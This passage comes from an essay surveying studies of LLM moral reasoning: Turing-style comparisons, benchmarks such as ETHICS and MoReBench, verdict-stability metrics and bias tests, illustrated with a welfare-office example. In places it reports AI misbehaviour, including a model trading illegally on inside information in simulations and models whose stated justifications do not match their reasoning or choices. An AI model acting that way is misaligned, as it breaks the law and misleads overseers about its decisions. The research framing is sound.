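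Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz objected in *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016) that such tests rest on imitation. A machine can pass by deceiving the judge, or by reasoning badly in ways the test doesn't reveal. Suppose the office's LLM had learned to continue payments whenever a letter mentioned a death, and to add a sentence of sympathy. A judge who read ten of its decisions might find nothing wrong, but the LLM would also continue payments to a claimant who wrote that their phone had died. Arnold and Scheutz wanted engineers to build systems whose reasoning people can inspect, and to verify beforehand that it leads to acceptable conduct.

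The comparative test answers part of this objection, because a machine can win without resembling a person. But the test doesn't examine the machine's process. That process would be easier to verify beforehand for the fourteen-day rule than for the LLM, because nobody can read through the LLM's billions of weights.

### ETHICS and Delphi

Other researchers compared models with recorded human verdicts. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset, which contains more than 130,000 examples collected from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. For short everyday stories, the correct answer was one that at least four out of five crowd workers gave. For longer stories from Reddit, it was the answer that won at least 95% of the votes. The researchers discarded stories that divided people, so the dataset contains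 no real dilemmas. Delphi, a model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, was trained on about 1.7 million judgements, and its answers also counted as correct if they agreed with those of crowd workers, who were mostly American. A high score on either test showed that a model could predict what most of these people would say.

### Machine and human answers side by side

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran both of Allen's tests on GPT-4. They prepared ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why an act was or was not wrong. Five of the acts harmed somebody, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the researchers used its first attempt. For the other, they picked the best passage from a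 class of 68 undergraduates.

The raters were 286 adults, roughly representative of the American population in age, sex and ethnicity. They first compared the passages without being told that a machine had written any of them, and only seven guessed that one had. They rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous, agreed with them more, and thought their author was a better person. They saw no reliable difference in compassion, emotion or bias.

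The overall effect size was 0.64, which is large by convention, but it measures how consistently the raters preferred GPT-4, not by how much. Averaged over the ten qualities, the median rater preferred GPT-4's passage in only about 1.4 more pairs than the student's. On intelligence, the quality with the widest gap, the median difference was three pairs out of ten.

The researchers then told the raters that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. About 80% of the raters were right more than half the time, and the success rate for individual pairs ranged from 58% to 82%. GPT-4 had therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the quality of its answers may have helped raters identify them.

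*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral problems in the *New York Times*. He is a much stronger opponent than an undergraduate in an introductory philosophy course. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated both sets of advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In the team's other study, raters also preferred a GPT model's explanations to those of ordinary people, but the differences were small.

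In a preprint, Dillion and colleagues wrote that language models had in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning. Scientific American reported this along with a warning from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus to treat such studies with skepticism. The title of the published paper refers only to *perceived* expertise, which is what the ratings support. People can often recognise good advice they could not have given, but they can also mistake fluent advice for good advice. GPT-4o may also have been trained on some of Appiah's columns, and so could have learned from the person it was being compared with.

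Newer models have since replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They may well win such comparisons more easily, but raters could prefer them for the same unclear reasons.

### What the raters may have been responding to

Whether raters agree with an answer may depend on who they think wrote it. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) gave 60 scenarios to 30 people, and 30 times to each of two versions of GPT-3.5, which are now very old. Some scenarios involved harming someone directly, some indirectly, and some had no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Another 230 people then read about 45 answers each. For each answer, they guessed whether a person or a machine had written it, earning five cents if they were right, and said whether they agreed with it.

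They identified the source correctly 64% of the time when the answers came from people and the older model, and 71% of the time with the newer one. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's answers and add a few typing errors. Accuracy fell below 60% but stayed above chance.

In scenarios about harming someone directly, readers agreed more with the machines' answers than with people's. Yet in all three kinds of scenario they agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, by 0.67 standard deviations for choices without moral stakes, 0.31 for indirect harm and 0.5 for direct harm. Readers may have rated answers lower because they suspected a machine wrote them. They may also have attributed answers they disliked to a machine, and the experiment cannot fully separate these explanations. Either way, Aharoni and colleagues were wise to collect the ratings before mentioning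 chatbots.

Raters who do not know the source may still respond to style. A published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the model's advantage to its wording. On the robbery, for example, the student wrote that the man had hurt someone innocent and hard-working to feed his addictions, while GPT-4 wrote about the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". GPT-4's passages were also longer, averaging 405 characters against 324. When the raters later explained how they had told the two apart, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length.

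The simplest form of this explanation is probably wrong. Aharoni and colleagues corrected the grammar of both sets of passages. In Garcia and colleagues' study, length and typing errors helped readers guess who had written an answer but did not predict whether they agreed with it. A formal or confident tone could still have had an effect. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes displays of confidence and emotion as cues that lead people to see a model as more human-like, particularly when it gives moral advice.

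The office could reduce the effect of style by having one clerk rewrite all the caseworkers' and the LLM's decisions before anyone rated them. Some effect would remain, because wording can carry part of the reasoning. "She could have telephoned" and "she could perhaps have telephoned" differ by one word, but only the second allows that the month may have been too hard for her to call.

Even if the raters responded only to the content, they were still judging finished answers. Aharoni, who had earlier tested whether psychopathic prisoners can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, points out that both GPT-4 and psychopaths can draw this distinction. He and his colleagues doubt that the model has moral intelligence, and they worry that people will trust it as if it did.

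### How a high correlation can hide disagreement

Researchers who compare ratings often report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Suppose the office asks its caseworkers and a new system to rate five excuses for a late report, from 0 (no excuse) to 10 (a complete excuse).

| Reason for the late report | Caseworkers' average | System |
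|---|---|---|
| She forgot | 3 | 0 |
| She was moving house | 5 | 2 |
| Her child was ill | 6 | 3 |
| She was nursing her dying father | 7 | 4 |
| She was unconscious in hospital | 9 | 6 |

The usual formula for the correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x and y are the two ratings of an excuse, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over all five. The caseworkers' average is 6 and the system's is 3. Each excuse lies exactly as far from one average as from the other: −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3. So r = 20 / √(20 × 20) = 1, a perfect correlation.

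But the system rates every excuse three points lower than the caseworkers do. If the office continued payments only for excuses rated 5 or more, the caseworkers' ratings would continue them in four cases and the system's in one. The woman nursing her father would lose her payments under the system's ratings. The formula doesn't reflect this difference because it subtracts each side's average from its ratings before comparing them.

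Stretching the ratings does not lower the correlation either. A system that doubled people's ratings and subtracted 4 would turn a 2 into a 0, a 5 into a 6 and a 7 into a 10, and r would still be 1.

A correlation can also be high because the cases are so different from one another. Suppose people rate three thefts 1, 2 and 3, three neutral acts such as gardening 4, 5 and 6, and three good acts 7, 8 and 9. A system that put the acts in the right groups but reversed the ratings within each group would still have a correlation of 0.8 with people's ratings, even though it rated the worst theft as the least bad of the three.

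In 2025 Matthew Grizzard and his colleagues looked for disagreement of this kind in two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, by comparing their ratings of 60 good, bad and neutral situations with the average ratings of 940 people. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the ratings were highly correlated but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. They also used little of the rating scale, so their ratings presumably bunched at a few points.

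This is good evidence against using these models, both now out of date, in place of people in a survey. It is weaker evidence about moral reasoning, because two sensible people can agree about why an act is wrong and still give it a 2 and a 4. One person's ratings might also look extreme beside averages over many people, which tend towards the middle of the scale when people disagree. If the caseworkers were too lenient with people they liked, a system that agreed with them perfectly would be too lenient as well.

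How often a model agrees with people can even depend on how researchers label the options. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers could shift when the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about how far models agree with people cannot be upheld.

### Whether ethics can have an answer key

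Agreement with people does not show that an answer is right. In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni, a philosopher and an AI researcher, argue that nobody can build a benchmark that measures how ethical a system is.

A benchmark is a set of examples and a way of scoring the answers. To test whether a program recognises animals, researchers show it labelled photographs and count its mistakes. This works because there is a fact about whether a photograph shows a zebra. An ethics benchmark would also need a fact about whether it is wrong to stop the claimant's payments.

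Moral realists believe that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Emotivists believe that someone who calls a decision wrong is expressing an attitude, which is neither true nor false. Error theorists believe that all moral claims are false, because nothing makes any of them true. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, which belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. LaCroix and Luccioni say that researchers who offer an ethics benchmark assume, usually without noticing, that realism is true and that they know the moral facts. If realism is false, the benchmark measures something else, such as how far a system shares the attitudes of the people who labelled the examples.

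One reply is that a program can learn to recognise unicorns even though there are none. LaCroix and Luccioni answer that the program learns from real pictures of unicorns, and that people agree about what a unicorn looks like. They accept that researchers could similarly test whether a system follows a society's conventions. But conventions differ between societies, and following them well does not make a system ethical.

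LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects more narrowly to using dilemmas as test questions, because they do not come with correct answers. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem to think about abortion and the doctrine of double effect, and it is useful partly because few people already have strong opinions about trolleys. Philosophers compare people's intuitions about similar cases and look for a theory that explains the differences. Taking a dilemma's answer from a survey, as some researchers proposed to do with the Moral Machine's data on car crashes, replaces a moral question with a fact about what people say they prefer.

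This narrower complaint is convincing. The general argument is harder to assess, because some test designers could accept much of it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their models as predicting "widespread moral judgments", which doesn't require moral facts to exist, but they also say that the dataset tests knowledge of what people should do. In such cases the dispute is partly about what to call the score. The name still matters, because a carmaker could use a survey to advertise its cars as more ethical than a rival's.

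LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that benchmarks would fail even if moral realism were true, because no dataset can cover the world's endless unusual situations. This shows that a good score is no guarantee, but the score may still be useful, just as a driving test is useful without including every road.

They would rather ask which values a system has, and whose they are. This would help the benefits office, whose caseworkers, claimants and ministers probably want different things from the LLM. But the office could learn that the LLM shares the ministers' values and still not know whether those values are any good.

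### More than one acceptable answer

A test does not have to assume that each case has a single correct answer. Lazar's standard of reasonableness allows for several. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) want future tests to give people and models the same task and to accept more than one reasonable approach to each case.

Suppose twelve experienced caseworkers read the claimant's letter. Seven would continue her payments, five would suspend them until a doctor's note arrived, and none would end them. An answer key based on the majority would mark five good caseworkers wrong. ETHICS would have excluded the case as ambiguous, although cases that divide sensible people are often the ones that need the most reasoning. A test of reasonableness could accept both answers and still fail a system that ended the payments because of the claimant's accent.

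A realist and an emotivist could mark this test together. They would disagree about why the answer about the accent is unreasonable, but both could reject it. LaCroix and Luccioni might reply that the marks still reflect only the markers' values. That may be true, but the same is true of an appeal panel that overturns a cruel decision, and we don't expect the panel to settle whether moral facts exist before it rules.

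The test needs a defensible account of what is reasonable, and Zhu and Lazar admit that this takes more philosophical work. Accepting several answers also makes the test easier to pass. A system that suspended every payment until more documents arrived would often give the same answer as some sensible caseworker, without having considered anyone's letter. Markers would have to score the system's reasons as well as its verdicts to detect this.

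## Do good reasons and stable verdicts show moral competence?

Marking a system's reasons is harder than marking its verdicts, because somebody has to decide what good reasoning about a case would include. Some researchers ask ordinary readers to pick the better of two answers, while others ask philosophers to write a marking scheme. But a system that gives excellent reasons might still reverse its verdict when somebody rewords the case, so researchers have also begun to test whether verdicts stay the same when they should.

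### Finding what matters in a messy case

Kilov and colleagues divided moral reasoning into five tasks. A person or model had to pick out the morally relevant features of a case, say how important each one was, explain why it mattered, reach an overall judgement, and say what further information would help. The researchers then showed 590 readers pairs of answers and asked which was better on each task, calling every author a "participant" whether it was a person or a model.

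The six models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on twelve cases from published research. None did significantly worse than people on any task, and four did significantly better at picking out relevant features. The advantage was modest, though. Each model's score is relative to the human answers, and the logistic formula used for the benefits office's risk score converts it into the probability that readers would prefer the model's answer to a person's. GPT-4o had the highest score for picking out features, 0.33, which corresponds to a probability of about 58%.

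Published cases usually leave out irrelevant details like the weather and use words such as "steal" that signal the moral issue. For a second experiment, the researchers took twelve unpublished cases, removed the morally loaded language and mixed the relevant facts with many irrelevant ones. Three of the six models did significantly worse than lay people at picking out relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done better than people in the first experiment, but its score fell to −0.35, equivalent to winning about 41% of comparisons. The models and the people did not differ significantly in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion.

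The researchers had chosen the best of several human answers to each case, so the models were compared with careful people rather than typical ones. They did this in both experiments, so it does not explain the decline. But the second experiment also had different cases, readers and writers of the human answers, any of which could have contributed.

Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment, and readers rated their answers no higher than lay people's. Perhaps training in philosophy doesn't help with everyday cases, or perhaps readers without that training cannot recognise better moral reasoning. If they cannot, their preferences are a poor way to measure the models too.

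### Marking answers against experts' criteria

For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead recruited 53 experts with a background in moral philosophy to write criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, in which an AI system either advises somebody or has to act itself. The experts wrote 23,018 criteria, about 23 for each dilemma, and weighted each criterion from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). For the claimant's letter, an expert might give +3 to noticing that her father is dying, +2 to asking whether she still qualifies, and −3 to advising the office to falsify the date of her report. Another language model then reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. The model's decisions matched those of human graders fairly well, with an F1 score of about 76 out of 100 in the category where it did worst.

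The criteria are meant to reward good reasoning for either conclusion. To check this, the researchers had two groups of experts write strong answers to the same 30 dilemmas, with one group arguing for the opposite conclusion to the other. The two groups' answers scored an average of 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a significant difference.

Those averages also show how hard it is to get full marks. The published formula implies a scale from −1 to 1, on which a score of 0.53 means meeting criteria that carry about three-quarters of the total weight. Chiu and colleagues concluded that frontier models' moral reasoning is lacking, and strong models typically score between 60 and 75 out of 100. The two sets of scores may not be on the same scale, so they don't show whether the experts or the models did better. But the experts also missed a good deal, so missing some criteria is not in itself a sign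 of poor moral reasoning.

### Letting models write the criteria

Zhu and Lazar attribute much of the models' poor showing to the test, which gave the philosophers and the models different tasks. The philosophers listed what a good answer should mention, while the models had to write an answer, and a good answer does not mention everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas too. The same judging model checked how many of the philosophers' points each model's list covered, weighted by importance.

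| Model | Experts' points its list covered (%) | Score for its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The three frontier models covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the experts' points. But Llama 3.2 3B, which is tiny by current standards at three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), covered 81.2%. Mistral 7B, also a small model, covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

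Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have a lot of moral knowledge, but their measure may not separate good moral reasoners from poor ones. Some of the experts' criteria may be so general that almost any long list covers them, since nearly every dilemma involves people whose interests a good answer should consider. One could test this by scoring each model's list against the experts' criteria for a different dilemma. If a list about rationing medicine covered most of the criteria for a case about a landlord, covering 85% of the criteria for its own case would be weak evidence that the model understood it.

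Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only the models made and 2,542 that only the experts made. The biggest difference was in advice about how to handle a dilemma, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or suggesting practical steps. But on consequences, harms and benefits, the experts made slightly more points of their own than the models did, 917 against 878.

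Zhu and Lazar also argue that some of the criteria are worded too narrowly. *MoReBench*'s experts were instructed not to tie a criterion to one particular line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 look for criteria that broke this instruction and propose more general versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed. Zhu and Lazar changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

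It is fair to hold a test to its own instructions, but a more general criterion is usually easier to meet, so scores would probably have risen even if the original criteria were fair. For example, an expert's criterion might require an answer to explain that the claimant found it hard to telephone because she was nursing her father. If the new version requires only that the answer consider why she was late, an answer that mentions her change of address might pass without connecting it to her father. GPT-5.4 was also one of the models whose scores rose, although its gain of 19.6 points was close to the average.

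With the new criteria, all 13 models scored between 84 and 92. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, scored 89.0, slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhu and Lazar have therefore shown that a low score on *MoReBench* is weak evidence of bad moral reasoning. A high score on their version is also weak evidence of good moral reasoning, because such different models score nearly the same. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could do well on these structured dilemmas and still be swayed by irrelevant framing.

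### Four conditions for a coherent set of verdicts

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, do without a marking scheme. They argue that before anyone can ask whether a system has the right values, its verdicts must fit together well enough to express some values. They propose four conditions:

- Verdict stability is close to what Lazar calls robustness. The verdict should not depend on wording or punctuation.
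- Monotonicity means that as one morally relevant quantity grows, such as the harm a chemical leak would do, the verdict may stay the same or switch, but does not swing back and forth.
- Decisiveness is close to what he calls consistency. The system should usually give the same verdict on the same case.
- Pareto viability, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, means that the system chooses an option if everyone with a stake in the decision prefers it and whoever is in charge permits it.

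Libert and colleagues tested these conditions in three simulated jobs, each ending in one decision. In the first, the model monitors an industrial site where a leak has begun. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions require it to wait for approval. In the second, it decides whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it either answers a customer's question about how a financial company uses personal data or only sends her a link to the privacy policy. The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times.

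The benefits office could calculate verdict stability in the same way. Suppose it rewrites the claimant's letter in five ways without changing any facts, then runs its LLM 100 times on each version. The LLM suspends her payments in 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 of the runs. The average is 0.5. To get the variance, the office squares each version's distance from the average, adds the squares, and divides by one less than the number of versions:

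(0.16 + 0.09 + 0 + 0.09 + 0.16) / 4 = 0.125

There would be some spread even if the wording made no difference, just as five sets of 100 coin tosses would rarely all produce 50 heads. With an average of 0.5 and 100 runs for each version, chance accounts for about

0.5 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.0025

Subtracting this leaves 0.1225 as the variance due to wording. With five versions the variance can be at most 0.30, which happens when two versions always get one verdict and three always get the other. The stability score is

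1 − √(0.1225 / 0.30) ≈ 0.36

where 1 would be perfect. (With five levels of seriousness, the researchers average over the levels before taking the square root.)

Libert and colleagues score monotonicity by dividing the overall change in the verdict rate, from the lowest level of seriousness to the highest, by the total of the changes between successive levels, ignoring their direction. Suppose a model recommends the expensive plan in 90%, 70%, 40%, 20% and then 30% of runs as the price rises. The rate changes by 60 points overall, but the individual changes total 80, so the model scores 0.75 before a small correction for chance. Decisiveness falls to 0 when the model chooses each option half the time. For Pareto viability, a model scores 1 if it chooses the agreed option in every run and 0 if it does so in half of them. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four scores,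 so a 0 on any condition makes it 0.

The conditions overlap more than the researchers suggest, because they average over the wordings before calculating decisiveness. If the LLM always suspended the payments on three versions of the letter and never on the other two, anyone who knew the version could predict the verdict, but the decisiveness score would be only 0.04. The LLM would therefore be penalized twice for being sensitive to wording.

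### How nine models did

None of the nine models met all four conditions in all three jobs. Their average overall scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6, and a model's score in one job was a poor predictor of its score in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the leak and 0.21 on the question about data. At one level of seriousness, rewording a scenario changed the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an action by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case.

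The models did better with changes that mattered. Of the 27 combinations of model and job, only five scored below 0.9 on monotonicity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan to the elderly customer in 96% of runs when it cost little more, but in 2% when it would have taken half her monthly pension.

A high score does not show moral competence. The office's fourteen-day rule, with a tick-box for exceptions that a manager has approved, would get a perfect score. It ignores how claimants phrase their letters, gives the same verdict on the same facts, and makes the exception when everyone agrees on it. Libert and colleagues describe their conditions as a minimum rather than a target. They also warn that training models to score well might produce rigid rule-followers with lists of exceptions.

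It is harder to say whether a low score shows a lack of competence. Libert and colleagues chose not to use a human baseline, yet they suggest that LLM agents are not currently the kind of thing that people can align with any set of values. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, changing "saved" to "die" moved philosophers' choices by 47 percentage points. The comparison with the 99-point result is loose, because psychologists designed that wording to sway people and 99 points was the worst of many results. But if caseworkers also failed the four conditions, failing them could not prove that a system lacks moral competence. The office would still have good reason to reject an LLM whose decisions depended on how a claimant phrased her letter.

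### A preference for inaction and for the word "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave models and people the same realistic dilemmas and looked for omission bias, a tendency to prefer harm caused by doing nothing to harm caused by acting. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did. Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. Such a model might answer "no" both when the office asks whether to stop the claimant's payments and when it asks whether to continue them.

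The bias towards "no" is more clearly a mistake, since no moral theory makes the right decision depend on which of two equivalent questions someone asks. Omission bias is more debatable. Many philosophers think doing harm is worse than allowing it, so a model that strongly prefers inaction might be closer to their view than most people are. The effect of omission bias would also depend on the office's default. A preference for inaction helps the claimant if payments continue until somebody stops them, but hurts her if they stop automatically after fourteen days.

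Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably causes both biases. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, and developers may have reduced the biases since.

### Emotional distractions

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested whether a model's verdict would change after it read or saw something emotional but unrelated. They took the idea from experiments on people, some of which critics dispute. In one, the smell of cinnamon rolls seemed to make shoppers more helpful. The researchers collected 30 short texts and 30 pictures, each pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, and placed them before moral questions. For example, a model might read about a picnic or a foul smell, then choose between helping and ignoring the victim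 of a hit-and-run.

Unpleasant material generally made the models less likely to choose the moral option. Shaw and colleagues report shifts of over 30% even in easy cases, but that figure comes from one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. This model did worse after every kind of text, even pleasant ones, so the drop may have come more from the added text than from its mood. Compared with neutral texts, unpleasant ones lowered the average rate of moral choices in easy cases by at most a little over 10 percentage points. GPT-4.1, the only one of the four models that wasn't small, showed no significant shift when judging other people's conduct. Letting models reason before answering reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Telling them to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

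These results do not necessarily conflict with Zhu and Lazar's finding that models can list most of the points that experts consider relevant. Zhu and Lazar did not try to distract the models, and the two studies measured different things. A caseworker with toothache might list every relevant fact in the claimant's letter and still be harsher than usual. The studies also used mostly different models, and in the tests on easy cases Shaw and colleagues allowed only answers too short to include any reasoning.

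To find out whether the findings conflict, researchers would have to give the same current models the same cases, with and without distractions, and ask each for a list of features and a verdict. If the distractions changed neither, Shaw and colleagues' result would probably reflect a weakness of small models. If they changed the verdict but not the list, something other than the listed features must have affected the verdict, and good lists like those Zhu and Lazar collected would be weaker evidence of moral competence.

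Shaw and colleagues also read some of the text that Qwen3-4B generated while reasoning. One passage was about whether an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, and how that could influence the user's decision. A bad mood is relevant to predicting what someone in that situation will do. The model may have been making that prediction instead of judging what the person ought to do, which could easily happen with a system that has learned to continue human stories.

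### High-minded explanations

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) suspect that models have learned to sound morally mature without being so. They gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the story of Heinz and the drug, and had other models assign each answer to one of Kohlberg's six stages. The scoring models placed 86% of more than 600 answers at the two highest stages, compared with about 20% for people. Asking the tested models to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no significant difference.

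The researchers call this moral ventriloquism. They admit that the argument may be circular, because the people who rate answers during training probably prefer talk of rights and dignity, which Kohlberg's highest stages also reward. They also did not check the stages against those assigned by human graders. All the models stayed at much the same stage across the dilemmas, which the researchers take as a sign that the models were not really reasoning about them. However, a philosopher might appeal to general principles in all six cases and still think hard about each one.

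More worryingly, they found that some models justified their choices in the language of the highest stages but chose actions that suited a lower stage. This gap was widest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and narrowest in two models trained to reason at length. For most models, the justification and the choice broadly agreed.

Finding such a gap requires assigning a stage to an action, which is difficult because Kohlberg scored explanations, not verdicts. It would be clearer to test whether a model's choice follows from the principle it gives. If the office's LLM writes that no deadline can outweigh a daughter's duty to her dying father and then suspends the payments, we can see the inconsistency without any theory of moral development.

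### Defending a verdict under questioning

A thoughtful person should also be able to answer objections. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tested this on the nine models that had failed the four conditions. Each model gave a verdict on 200 difficult dilemmas. A judging model identified the kind of argument behind each verdict and asked the questions that apply to that kind of argument. Someone who argues from consequences, for instance, has to say how likely those consequences are. Two judging models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then marked the replies.

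Most models defended themselves well. The judges found a failure in 18.2% of the defences they marked, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for about two-thirds of the failures. Even these two seldom contradicted themselves. More often they weakened their claims when challenged, which could be a fault or a reasonable response to a good question. The judges were also among the models tested, but Claude, one of the judges, had one of the worst results, so it was not simply favouring itself.

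The same models could therefore argue well for a verdict in one study and change their verdicts when cases were reworded in another. The studies used different cases, so no one has shown a model arguing well for a verdict that it would have reversed if the case had been reworded. This seems likely, though, because an LLM can easily argue for either side of a case.

Henselmans and colleagues also compared the reasoning before each verdict with the justification the model gave afterwards. For every model whose reasoning they could read, the two used different kinds of argument on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Models often reasoned from values and then defended their verdict by its consequences. The mismatch may be harmless, since a caseworker moved by the father's illness might write only that the claimant still qualifies. But someone who read only the justification could think that the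 LLM decided mainly by outcomes, and would then predict its next decision badly.

### What models do when they can act

Some inconsistencies appear only when a model has to act. In another experiment, Libert and colleagues used a scenario that gives a model an incentive to trade shares illegally on inside information. They varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. DeepSeek V3.1 traded illegally in 5.3% of runs at the lowest setting and 53.3% at a medium one. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 refused at every setting. An engineer who raised the temperature to make DeepSeek's prose livelier might not realise that this also made illegal trading more likely. These models are now old, but newer ones have the same kind of setting, so an office that tested its LLM at one temperature and used it at another might not know how it would behave.

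### Telling competence from imitation

Haas and colleagues worry that a model may only imitate moral reasoning, and none of these tests rules that out. Small models can write good lists of considerations, a simple checklist can give stable verdicts, and a clever debater can defend almost any position. A better test would use cases in which imitation and competence should lead to different decisions.

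The office could invent a benefit with an unusual purpose, so that the LLM could not copy its verdicts from similar cases in its training data. It could then write pairs of letters in which the less moving letter makes the stronger case. In the plain letter, the claimant states in flat official prose that her father is dying, that nobody else can nurse him and that her income has not changed. In the moving letter, she describes long nights at the hospital but mentions that her father recovered two months ago and that she has since found a well-paid job. If the LLM has only learned what letters from deserving claimants sound like, it should suspend payments more often in response to the plain letter, whereas if it responds to the facts, it should suspend them more often in response to the moving one.

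Before showing the LLM any letters, the office would have it list which facts should change its decision, and how. The office would then vary the relevant and irrelevant parts of the letters separately, as Haas and colleagues suggest, and record what the LLM did with the payments as well as what it wrote. It would also replace "stop" with "continue" in the question, and sometimes put a paragraph about a foul smell first.

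If the facts that the LLM had named predicted its decisions across hundreds of letters, while tone, wording and smells made almost no difference, that would be good evidence of competence. Decisions that followed the tone, even though the LLM named the right facts every time, would be evidence of imitation. The caseworkers should take the same test. If their decisions followed the tone as much as the LLM's did, following the tone could not by itself show that the LLM was only imitating moral reasoning.

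## Does it matter that a human decides about a person?

Even if the benefits office's LLM did as well as the caseworkers on every test, the claimant might want a person to decide whether she keeps her payments. European law gives her some right to a human decision. Researchers have studied how real officials, mostly judges setting bail, make decisions. Many fall well short of the careful official, with time to read her letter, whom defenders of this right usually imagine.

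### What a person can offer

The claimant gets the same risk score as anyone else with two late reports and one change of address, but a caseworker can find out why she moved. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which those who want to replace flawed officials with machines tend to overlook.

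Caseworkers generalise too. A caseworker who believes that a woman nursing her father is probably not hiding income is relying on what he knows about other people. But he can also use a fact that the form has no field for. The LLM can do this as well, since it reads the letter, so the appeal to individual attention is a better argument against the score than against the LLM.

A person can also show mercy by treating someone less harshly than the rules allow. The caseworker might think the claimant could have telephoned, but still be lenient because she has enough to bear this month. The office could program its software to be lenient with everyone nursing a dying parent, but those claimants would then have a right to leniency, so it would no longer be mercy.

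Many claimants would rather have a right than rely on an official's mercy, because officials are not equally merciful to everyone. In Virginia, a risk score identifies offenders whom judges could keep out of prison, but judges often depart from the recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine* that an offender's age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient sentences than recommended, but black offenders received longer ones.

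The claimant can argue with a caseworker. If the caseworker says she should have telephoned, she can tell him that her father's flat has no signal. The LLM might reply more patiently than he would, but Darwall would presumably say that only the caseworker can recognise that she is entitled to an answer.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that, in a democracy, people who judge others should be subject to the same kind of judgement themselves. The caseworker could lose his job and need the benefit next year, which could never happen to the LLM. This idea of respect is attractive, but it does not guarantee much. A judge from a rich family is unlikely to stand trial for stealing food, and a claimant may feel insulted by a fellow citizen who spends forty seconds on her letter.

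*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it, so a person who merely signed the refusal would not have helped her.

### How officials decide

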